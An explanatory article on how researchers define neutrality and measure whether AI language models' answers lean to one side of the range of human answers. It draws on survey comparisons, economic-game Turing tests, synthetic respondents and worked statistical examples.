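# Do AI answers lean to one side of the range of human answers?

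## What would count as neutral among human answers?

A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word-piece. People ask language models many questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a city should close streets to cars, how strict gun laws should be, or what makes a life go well. People disagree about these questions, so nearly any answer a model gives will agree with somebody. Even when each answer sounds like a person's, the answers as a whole can lean, meaning that they regularly fall toward one side of the answers that people give.

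Researchers study leans partly because models influence the people who use them. In experiments, researchers have found that talking with a model can change people's political attitudes even when nobody set out to persuade them, as Stray, Yang and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). Social scientists have also begun to use models in place of survey respondents. But calling a set of answers slanted requires some idea of what unslanted answers would look like, and there are several incompatible ideas about that.

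### How a model arrives at an answer

At each step a model assigns a probability to every word-piece that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the answer letters therefore work like the shares in a poll. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured these probabilities on US survey questions for nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. In their example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 has to answer as a Democrat how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model gave the four options log-probabilities of −0.6 ("a great deal"), −0.8 ("a fair amount"), −13.4 ("not too much") and −14.8 ("not at all"). Converted to percentages that add up to 100, these are 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost zero for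 the other two.

The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws an answer. The software divides each log-probability by the temperature, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the gun question keeps its shares of 55% and 45%. At 0.5, they become 60% and 40%. At 0, the software always takes the most likely option, so the model always answers "a great deal", which hides the nearly even split. For this reason, *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) treats a single response as one draw and asks researchers to report the number of draws, the temperature and the whole distribution of responses.

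A default answer is the one a model gives when nobody tells it to answer as a particular kind of person. A persona prompt tells it to answer as a described person, such as a 60-year-old woman from Texas. Santurkar and colleagues tried supplying the persona as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as a plain instruction to pretend. *AI Behavioral Science* stresses that one system can produce several behavioural profiles depending on the prompt, so a lean in the default answers describes only one of the many ways a model can answer. The provider of a commercial model may also add hidden instructions, so even default answers can reflect outside direction.

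### Range, centre and spread

To find a lean, researchers compare a model's answers with a human reference distribution, which is the share of a stated human population that gave each possible answer. Santurkar and colleagues built theirs from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, counting the answers to each question and weighting respondents to correct for biases in the sample. These shares are estimates. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that the estimates become less reliable as groups are defined more narrowly. A poll may reach many women and many older people but few older women of a particular religion.

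A model can agree with the reference in three separate ways. An answer is in range if more than a negligible share of the population also gives it. The centre is right if the model's average answer matches the human average. The spread is right if the model's answers differ from one another as much as people's answers do.

Suppose a town asks its residents how many evenings a week the library should stay open, and half say two while half say four. The average is three, and every resident's answer is one evening away from it. A model that always answers "four" is in range, since half the town agrees, but its average is one evening too high and its answers have no spread. A model that always answers "three" matches the town's average, but its answers also have no spread, and no resident gave that answer. A model that answers "three" half the time and "five" the other half matches the town's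 spread, but its average is one evening too high and no resident gave either answer.

You can check whether an answer falls within the human range from that answer alone. Centre and spread can be measured only over many answers, so a lean is easy to miss in ordinary use. Models have given plausible answers with a badly wrong spread. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, a view that many Americans held and many others did not. However, Wu and Bodhwani observe that where people largely agree, a model's answers should be concentrated too.

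### Four meanings of "neutral"

Suppose the same town now asks its residents whether the library should open on Sundays, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Eighty per cent choose 5 and twenty per cent choose 1. If a model answers the question ten times, four common ideas of neutrality each require something different of it.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Ten answers from a neutral model |
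|---|---|
| The middle of the population (the median resident) | 5 every time |
| Equal distance from the two groups | 3 every time |
| The same mix of answers as the population | 5 eight times, 1 twice |
| No position | No number at all |

A model that is neutral by one of these standards leans by another. The town's average answer is 4.2, so by the same-mix standard, a model that always answers 5 is too favourable to Sunday opening, and one that always answers 3 is not favourable enough.

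Treating the middle answer as neutral is appealing when most answers fall near the centre of a scale, but here the middle answer is always the majority's. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the middle isn't neutral even in the easier cases, because moderate views, though they lie between left and right, are a political position like any other.

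*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims: presenting the whole spectrum of reasonable answers, faithfully following a requested perspective, and matching the mix of human answers, which it calls distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the third aim, in which 70% of a population holds an opinion and the model gives that opinion 70% of the time. But the mix exists only across many answers, so somebody who asks once about Sunday opening gets one side's view. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular instance.

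Stray and colleagues use a survey to test for equal distance. They first rule out any answer to a question if an alternative would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. From the remaining answers, they pick the one that both sides approve of equally. They tried this on 20 contested US issues with 7,434 participants, who stated their own position and rated answers from five early-2026 models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's default answers averaged 0.72 with the more liberal side and 0.60 with the more conservative side, while Grok 4.1's averaged 0.61 and 0.60. When GPT-5.4 gave each side one short paragraph, its scores were 0.69 and 0.68. Grok's default answers were just as even but had lower approval from both sides, and they passed the first step on only one of the 20 issues.

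Even the two-paragraph answers did not satisfy everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower than for an answer that took their own side, and one participant rejected the idea that school vouchers had two sides.

With a split of 80 to 20, equal approval also gives the smaller group as much weight as a group four times its size. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of an AI-written encyclopedia and its older rival, instead defines a neutral text as one that presents all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally. Read literally, this definition would give the opponents of Sunday opening a fifth of the space. Stray and colleagues accept that proportional approval may suit some cases. They start from equality because smaller groups are often less powerful, and because they think neutrality is meant to produce a source that people on both sides keep trusting.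 They also acknowledge the well-developed objection that formal equality between unequal parties reproduces the status quo.

A definition of neutrality also has to set how small a group can be before an answer may leave it out. Stray and colleagues point to a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions, the rule guarantees representation to every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. The opponents of Sunday opening are 20% of the town, so they have that guarantee only if the answer has room for at least five positions. If it had room for two, they would need to be at least half the town.

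A model can favour one side even by declining to answer. Fisher and colleagues list refusal among the workable approximations to neutrality, but argue that inaction implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. An evasive answer can also imply a view. If a user asks what share of the budget schools should get, a model that only states the current share may appear to endorse it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which draws its standards from interviews with senior experts, is stricter about refusal. It considers it neutral to write the case for one side when a user openly asks for it, and treats refusing as a failure of neutrality.

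Written definitions still require judgement. When four language models rated the two encyclopedias for *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, all four gave the same rating to 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of the Grokipedia texts, though their ratings were usually within a point of each other. Stray and colleagues note that many studies compare models with opinion polls, but nobody has argued that the distribution of human opinion is itself "neutral". A lean measured against such a distribution describes where a model's answers fall, and showing that they ought to fall somewhere else takes a further argument.

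### Whose answers count

Whether a model leans to one side also depends on the population it is compared with. Suppose 80% of people favour a policy in a country of 50 million, and 30% favour it in a neighbouring country of 150 million. Support across the two is 42.5%. A model that favours the policy in 60% of its answers leans against it compared with the smaller country, but toward it compared with the larger country or the two combined. The people a policy affects may differ again. For example, library staff who would have to work on Sundays may be less in favour of Sunday opening than the rest of the town. Statistics cannot settle which of these groups should count. Santurkar and colleagues, who used the US public as their reference, warn that matching it exactly may not be desirable, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time.

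A model can closely match the answers of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still chooses option A half the time overall, as people do, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

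If the language of a question determined the population, answers to a question in Greek would be compared with the range of Greek opinion. Models do answer differently by language, but *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) gives no evidence that asking in Greek brings their answers closer to what Greeks think. The study had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own passages for and against. Most of the variation came from the wording of individual prompts. Of the remaining, systematic variation, the prompting language and its interactions with topic accounted for 62%, and everything to do with the choice of model for 12%. The differences between languages did not align with cultural values beyond chance.

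### Questions with a correct answer

Where a question has a correct answer, human opinion is the wrong standard. If three people in ten believe that antibiotics kill viruses, a model with the same mix of answers would repeat the error three times in ten, and a model halfway between the believers and everyone else would do no better. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum on the US government's purchases of language models, applies truth-seeking to requests for factual information and treats ideological neutrality as a separate principle. Stray and colleagues likewise chose questions of value for their test, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing.

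The two kinds of question are hard to separate. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes about sources and how to interpret them, and a policy question usually contains some of each kind. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* sets a different standard for each type of prompt, such as a balanced presentation that does not steer the reader for a "should" question and a correction that does not overshoot for a question with a false premise. Fisher and colleagues warn that balance in the wrong place does harm, because giving opposing views equal room can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

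### Siding with a group, and raising a topic too often

A model can lean in two ways. The first is that, over many questions, its answers fall closer to one group's than to another's, such as women's rather than men's, or one party's rather than another's. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT, and all four models were slightly more inclined to represent women's values.

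The other form concerns what a model brings up. An open question has no list of options, so the answer can raise any topic. Suppose 5% of people, asked to name the biggest problem facing their country, mention water shortages, and a model mentions them in 40% of its answers. Each of those answers is within the range of human answers, and none has to take a side in a dispute. Detecting the excess requires comparing how often people mention water shortages with how often the model does.

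## Can answers that each look human still lean to one side?

They can. In the classic Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave three AI systems suitable prompts, and participants did no better than chance at picking out the person. But a generous person and a miser would both pass that test, so a machine that passes might answer like either. Finding out which requires comparing many of its choices with many people's.

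### A Turing test for decisions

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, made such a comparison with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their human data came from 108,314 people in more than 50 countries. Of these, 19,719 filled in a Big Five questionnaire, which scores five personality traits, and 88,595 played economic games on MobLab, a classroom platform. Most of the players were college and high school students. Each chatbot answered every question and played every role 30 times, in separate sessions, with the same instructions as the people. Because chatbots can't be paid, the researchers asked them how they would act.

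They used six games:

- **Dictator:** one player splits a sum of money with somebody who has no say.
- **Ultimatum:** a proposer offers a split, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.
- **Trust:** an investor passes any part of a sum to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to return.
- **Public goods:** four players each decide how much to pay into a pot, and every player receives half of the total.
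- **Bomb risk:** a player opens as many of 100 boxes as they like and earns money for each, but loses everything if one holds a bomb.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** over five rounds, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn most between them if both cooperate, but a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator.

For each role, the test works as follows:

1. Draw one action at random from the chatbot's sessions and one from the human data.
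2. Look up what share of people chose each of the two actions.
3. The chatbot wins if its action is the more common one among people, loses if it is the less common one, and ties if they are equally common.

In the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 45.12% of people cooperated and 54.88% defected, so defecting counts as the more typical move. GPT-4 cooperated 91.67% of the time. Its move was more typical than the person's only when it defected and the person cooperated, in 0.0833 × 0.4512, or 3.8%, of pairings. Its move was less typical when it cooperated and the person defected, in 0.9167 × 0.5488, or 50.3%, of pairings.

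| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person, average of all roles | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3.5, average of all roles | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4, average of all roles | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4 as Ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 as Trust investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |

GPT-4 won or tied more often than a random person would, so it passed. GPT-3.5 did so less often, and failed.

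### Generous, trusting and cooperative

Nearly all of the two chatbots' choices fell within the human range, but most fell on one side of it. Compared with the median person, they gave away more as dictator, offered more as proposer, returned more as banker and contributed more to the public pot. GPT-4 offered exactly half the money in every standard session as dictator and as proposer. Many people gave, returned or contributed nothing, but neither chatbot ever did. As investor, GPT-4 usually invested half its money, which was more than people invested, except for a group who invested everything.

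The gap was widest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-3.5 cooperated in 76.67% of first rounds and GPT-4 in 91.67%, about twice the human rate. But when the other player defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated defected in the second.

Mei and colleagues summarised these tendencies in a single number. They supposed that a player tries to maximise

*b* × (own payoff) + (1 − *b*) × (partner's payoff),

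where *b* = 1 describes a purely selfish player and *b* = 0 a purely selfless one. For each value of *b*, they calculated how far the player's actual choices fell short of the best available ones, given how people play. The best fit was *b* = 0.5 for both chatbots, meaning that they acted as if a dollar for the partner were worth as much as a dollar for themselves. For people it was 0.6, though people varied more and the formula predicted them less well.

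Not every result leaned the same way. As responder in the Ultimatum game, GPT-4 was most often willing to accept as little as $1, as a player interested only in money would be, and *b* = 1 fitted that game best. On the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than 32.4% of people, and GPT-3.5 higher than 17.2%. The chatbots therefore described themselves as less agreeable than most people while playing more generously. Mei and colleagues treat agreeableness and a tendency to cooperate as separate things, but the contrast is a reason not to infer one lean from another.

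### Why a leaning player can pass

The test scores only how common an action is among humans, regardless of which side of the human range it falls on. A player who always makes the most common human move can never lose. As proposer, GPT-4 always offered half, the most common human offer, so it won about two-thirds of the draws and tied the rest.

In the town where 80% of residents strongly favour Sunday opening and 20% strongly oppose it, a model that always answers "strongly in favour" beats a random resident 20% of the time, ties 80% of the time and never loses. A model that copies the town's mix exactly wins 16% of the time, ties 68% and loses 16%. The test therefore ranks the one-sided model above the faithful copy. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot with the human mix of actions would win and lose equally often. GPT-4 passed with more wins than losses, which is a sign that its mix was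 different.

A judge who knew the model's habits would do much better. If shown one answer in favour and one against, the judge would know that the model had given the one in favour. Mei and colleagues describe this version of the test in a footnote, and point out that an AI that always plays the most common move would fail it. They used a judge without such knowledge because that is closer to what Turing described.

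Averaging across games hides leans too. GPT-4 passed overall even though it lost the Prisoner's Dilemma comparison about 13 times for every win.

Mei and colleagues do not count the chatbot's narrower range of answers as evidence that a chatbot is unlike a person. The human data mostly contain one choice per person, so their spread shows how much people differ from each other. The chatbot's 30 sessions all come from one system, so their spread shows how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. A single person who answered 30 times might be just as consistent.

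By the same reasoning, a chatbot that is more generous than the median person is unremarkable, since half of all people are too. But its generosity matters more than one person's, because it may shape the advice given to millions of people rather than the decisions of one household.

### Later chatbots

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), Xie, Liu and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the test with leading models from five companies, collecting 50 answers per role. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's choices and people's, which is roughly how far the model's choices would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution.

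| Player | Wins | Losses | Cooperates in first round | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 24.1% | 100% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 36.0% | 100% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 37.2% | 94% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 43.5% | 100% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 52.9% | 60% | 22.2 |
| Random person | 39.5% | 39.5% | 45% | 0 |

Xie and colleagues say all five models can pass, although Claude and Gemini lost more often than they won, as GPT-3.5 had. All five cooperated more than people. This would be unlikely if each model counted as one person, since five people drawn at random would all cooperate only about 2% of the time. But the models are hardly independent draws. Each of the four models other than Gemini was closer to the other three than to people.

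Llama won the test most often but was only fourth closest to the human population. Of all the versions Xie and colleagues tried, a June 2023 release of GPT-3.5 was the closest, probably because its choices were more varied.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, an independent team (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four of the games. GPT-4o passed in every role, although in all 100 runs it gave exactly $50 as dictator and would accept $1 as responder. The small Llama-3.1-8B came closest to the human spread but failed in two roles, more than any other model they tested.

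By 2026, some models cooperated more than people do and others less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) ran 25 models through 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100% of first rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9%, but GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round. Over all rounds, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments. The all-round rates partly reflect the opponents, some of which followed fixed strategies such as always defecting, and the leading models played each combination of game and opponent only once. Still, gaps this large rule out any general claim that chatbots are more cooperative than people.

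Newer models do not match the human distribution either. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on first-round play in nine game roles, converting every choice to a scale from 0 to 100. The average Wasserstein distance from people was 21.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.7 for Claude Opus 5. Resampling the human players gave a distance of only 2.0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the distances were 57.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 43.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These distances would result if 43% of the people cooperated, Claude always did and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The distances alone don't show whether each model cooperated more or less than people, and Huang and colleagues do not state this interpretation, but it fits the earlier human data.

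### Combinations of answers that match nobody

The comparisons so far have each concerned a single decision, but a real person makes many related decisions. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's default choices with those of 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles. Only 30 of these people made choices that differed from the model's by an average of no more than 10% of each game's range. This count is hard to interpret without a measure of how closely people resemble each other, because any one real player might also resemble few others.

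*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) studies synthetic respondents, which are models that answer surveys in place of people. Suppose half of a town's residents want longer library hours and a higher local tax to pay for them, and the other half want neither. A synthetic sample could match the 50% share on both questions even if each respondent's two answers were independent of each other. Half of the sample would then want one without the other, which nobody in the town does, even though each answer on its own is one that residents give.

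With 100 questions, hardly any two people give identical answers, so looking for exact matches would be useless. Kumagae and Kaneko use distances:

1. Treat each respondent's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers.
2. For each real person, find the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only the 5% of people with the poorest matches exceed.
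3. Do the same for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person.
4. Divide the first value by the second.

The result is the *respondent coverage gap*. A value of 1 means the synthetic sample covers people as well as another human sample would, and a value of 1.27 means the distance at the 95th percentile is 27% larger. The *off-support ratio* reverses step 2 by starting from each synthetic respondent and finding the nearest real person. A value above 1 means some synthetic respondents are unusually far from any real person.

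Kumagae and Kaneko took human answers to 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 people). They had six models answer under persona prompts, then compared 100 synthetic respondents at a time with 100 real people who fitted the same description. They made the same comparison for two simple statistical generators. One draws each answer independently in the human proportions, like the imaginary library sample. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how answers to pairs of questions correlate.

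| Source of respondents | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 0.72 to 1.01 | 1.28 to 1.37 | 0.84 to 1.21 |

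All six models covered people less well than the generator that answers each question independently, but they failed in different ways. On the values survey, Llama-3.3-70B had a coverage gap of 1.275 but an off-support ratio of only 0.722, so its respondents clustered around typical people and unusual people had no close match. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B had an off-support ratio of 1.213, so some of its respondents were unlike anyone in the human sample. Neither measure has a direction, so neither can be used to tell whether the people left out are mainly on one side.

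Part of the gap arose because the models gave answers to individual questions in the wrong proportions. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human shares on each question, the coverage gap fell to 1.13–1.15 on the values survey and 1.18–1.23 on the election survey, removing roughly 30 to 50% of the excess over 1. The rest came from how answers to different questions combined, which can't be seen by comparing one question at a time.

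Larger samples narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 people on a subset of the values survey, the independent generator reached 1.003, while the three models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13. Showing a model all of its earlier answers, instead of three at most, reduced the gap for every model on both surveys. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the independent generator on the election survey. No setting brought any model down to the copula's level, but the copula had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they used for the comparison. They tested only ordinary prompting on US surveys, and left open whether richer life stories or extra training on survey data would do better.

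## How is a lean measured?

Researchers first score the model's answer to each question, then test whether the scores over many questions add up to a larger lean than chance would produce. Each step has several methods, which can give conflicting results for the same answers.

Suppose a town asks residents how much it should spend on street lighting, and the options are 1 for "much more", 2 for "a little more", 3 for "the same" and 4 for "less". Men and women choose each option in different proportions, and a language model picks 2 every time.

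| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 2.50 |
| Women | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 2.15 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 25% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 2.325 |

### Scores that point to a side

The simplest score is the standardised difference of means:

*d* = (model's average − people's average) / people's standard deviation

The standard deviation of residents' answers is 1.01, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean of 2.325, which is 1.019. The model's score is (2 − 2.325) / 1.01 = −0.32. Its answer is about a third of a standard deviation below the residents' mean, toward the low end of the scale, where people want more lighting. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine scores from questions with scales of different lengths.

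The choice of standard deviation matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, gives the usual formula for comparing two groups, which pools their standard deviations:

σ = √( [(*n*₁ − 1)SD₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2) )

Pooling the two standard deviations works badly for a model that always gives the same answer. The model's standard deviation is 0, so with equal sample sizes the pooled value drops to 0.71 and the score moves further from zero, to −0.46, although the model's answer hasn't changed. Dividing by the human standard deviation alone avoids this.

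The standardised difference uses only averages, so a model that answered 1 half the time and 3 half the time would also score −0.32. A low score also doesn't mean that a model answers like a woman. Women's average is only 0.17 standard deviations below the joint average, so a model that scores −0.32 is further below it than women are.

A second score compares the two groups directly. Zhang and colleagues used it on survey answers:

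log-likelihood ratio = ln(share of men who give the answer / share of women who give it)

Answer 2 scores ln(0.30 / 0.35) = −0.15, and the minus sign means women give it more often. Answer 1 scores −0.41, answer 3 scores +0.18 and answer 4 scores +0.69. If a model varies its answers, its score is the average of these values, weighted by how often it gives each answer. For their charts, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as leaning toward neither group if its score was within 0.02 of zero. A score of 0.02 is about what an answer would get if 30.6% of one group and 30.0% of the other gave it.

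The log-likelihood ratio doesn't require a numbered scale, so it also works for options such as a list of political parties. But it depends only on the ratio between the shares of each group that give an answer. If 2% of men and 1% of women give an answer, it scores +0.69, the same as if 20% and 10% did, even though a handful of respondents may account for the first difference. If some men but no women in the sample give an answer, its score is infinite. Researchers can merge rare options or add a small number to every count, but should decide which before they see the model's answers.

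A third score compares the model's distance from each group's average:

squared-error difference = (women's average − model's average)² − (men's average − model's average)²

For the lighting question this is 0.15² − 0.50² = −0.23, again on the women's side. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, used a version of this score on ratings of how likely 160 fact-checked claims were to harm some groups more than others. For each topic, they averaged the squared errors over all claims and took the difference between the women's figure and the men's. They then took the absolute value, so their test statistic doesn't show which group the model was closer to. The two errors, which they also report, do show this.

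Neumann and colleagues first converted the ratings to z-scores, separately for people and for the model, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This prevents a model from looking different merely because it uses more of the scale. It also removes any general tendency of the model to give higher ratings than people, which in some studies would be the lean researchers were looking for.

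The squared-error difference has two further weaknesses. First, it keeps growing after the model has passed a group's average. A model that matched women's average exactly would score −0.12, while one that always answered 1, which is far from both averages, would score −0.93 and so look much closer to women than the model that matched them. Second, the score depends on how many people rated each claim. On average, six or seven ratings per claim came from men and three or four from women, and an average of fewer ratings is less stable. If ratings of the same claim had a variance of 1, this would add about 0.15 to the men's squared error and 0.30 to the women's, so a model equally far from both would seem closer to men. Neumann and colleagues' significance test allows for this by resampling the ratings in the original group sizes, but the raw errors do not.

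### Distances that have no side

On a survey scale, the Wasserstein distance counts moves in steps. To match the model on the lighting question, 25% of residents would have to move up one step from 1, 27.5% would move down one step from 3, and 15% would move down two steps from 4. The distance is 0.25 + 0.275 + 0.30 = 0.825. In general,

*W* = Σ |*F*(model, *k*) − *F*(people, *k*)|,

where *F* is the share of answers at option *k* or lower, and the sum runs over all options.

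The difference between the averages uses the same moves but subtracts the upward ones from the downward ones, which gives 0.575 − 0.25 = 0.325. The Wasserstein distance adds them, so it combines two faults, a wrong average and too little spread. It is also never negative, so it doesn't show which side the model is on.

Santurkar and colleagues turned the distance *W* into an alignment score, 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of options, and averaged it over all questions. The lighting model would score 1 − 0.825/3 = 0.725. For comparison, they also scored 60 US demographic groups against the whole US public, and every group scored higher than any of the nine models.

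The Jensen-Shannon distance treats the options as unordered. It starts from the average *M* of the model's shares *P* and the human shares *Q*:

JS divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The distance is the square root of this value. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. For the lighting model, it is 0.68.

Santurkar and colleagues explain why the order of the answer options can matter. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible. A measure that ignores order scores the two models equally, but on a four-point scale the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. However, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language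 Models* that only about 40% of the answer sets in the same survey collection were ordered scales. For the others, the Wasserstein distance imposes an artificial order. The Jensen-Shannon distance has its own weakness, since options that hardly anybody chooses can inflate it. Merzlyakova and colleagues reported both distances and their average.

The following table applies all five measures to the lighting question for four imaginary respondents. A minus sign means a lean toward women's answers, and both distances are measured from the combined answers of men and women.

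| Respondent | Standardised difference | Log-likelihood ratio | Squared-error difference | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 2 | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.23 | 0.825 | 0.68 |
| Copies women's shares | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.175 | 0.08 |
| Copies everyone's shares | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks each option equally often | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.12 | 0.175 | 0.11 |

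The copy of women's answers and the random picker have the same Wasserstein distance, although the copy leans toward women and the random picker toward men. Researchers can find which group a model leans toward by measuring its distance to each group separately. For example, the model that always answers 2 is closer to women's answers (0.75) than to men's (0.90).

### The most-common-answer trap

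On all three signed scores, the model that always answers 2 leans more strongly toward women than a perfect copy of women's answers does. Its log-likelihood ratio is −0.15, compared with −0.06 for the copy. Because the copy matches women's answers perfectly, resemblance to women cannot explain the model's stronger score.

This happens because 2 is the most common answer overall and is more common among women (35%) than among men (30%). Any respondent who always gives the most common answer will get the same score, even if gender has nothing to do with it. If women agree with each other slightly more than men do across a whole survey, such a respondent will seem to side with women throughout. Language models often repeat one popular answer, so this is a realistic risk.

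A model can seem to lean toward one group only because it prefers popular answers. Researchers can check for this with a most-common-answer baseline. They score an imaginary respondent who always gives the most common human answer, then subtract that score from the model's score on each question. On the lighting question, the result is −0.15 − (−0.15) = 0, so the model's answer gives no evidence of a lean toward women beyond a preference for the popular answer.

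The random picker in the table shows the opposite problem. Men's answers are spread more evenly than women's, so picking options at random produces a score on the men's side. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports this effect in real models. The models tended to give balanced answers, and each one consistently seemed most aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Differences in training had little influence on which group came out closest, so the comparison reflected the human groups more than the models.

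The unadjusted score describes whose answers the model's resemble, which may be all a user cares about. Subtracting the baseline gives an adjusted score, which shows whether anything other than popularity is needed to explain the resemblance. A model that gives the most common answer to every question will have an adjusted score of zero. To tell whether such a model sides with women or follows the majority, researchers need questions on which the most common answer is more common among men. A model that sides with women should sometimes depart from the popular answer on those questions. Zhang and colleagues compared their average log-likelihood ratio with zero rather than with the baseline, which affects how to interpret their finding about gender.

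### From one question to many

A single question cannot establish a lean. Suppose a researcher asks 40 questions, and the model's answer falls on the women's side in 28 of them. The sign test treats each question as a coin toss. If both sides were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur with a probability of about 0.02. This probability is the *p*-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05. Zhang and colleagues used a test of this kind to check whether models erred more often to the left or to the right when they misjudged the political stance of news articles.

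However, the sign test should assume a fair coin only if a respondent with no lean would land on each side equally often. Suppose the most common answer falls on the women's side in 26 of the 40 questions, and the model gives the most common answer on 30 of the 40. With the most common answer as the baseline, those 30 questions are ties, which the sign test leaves out. If the model is further toward women than the baseline on six of the other ten questions and further toward men on four, the apparent lean almost disappears (*p* = 0.75).

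The sign test also ignores the size of each score. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly accounts for size by ranking the scores from smallest to largest, regardless of sign, and adding up the ranks on each side. Suppose the 28 scores on the women's side are all smaller in size than the 12 on the men's side. The women's side then gets ranks 1 to 28, totaling 406, and the men's side gets ranks 29 to 40, totaling 414. These totals are nearly equal, so the Wilcoxon test would find no lean, even though the sign test finds a significant one. Both results are correct, and reporting only one would be incomplete, because the model sides with women more often but with men more strongly.

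Both tests assume the questions are independent, but survey questions often aren't. Ten questions about working mothers may largely measure one attitude, and so provide much less evidence than ten unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group when estimating uncertainty.

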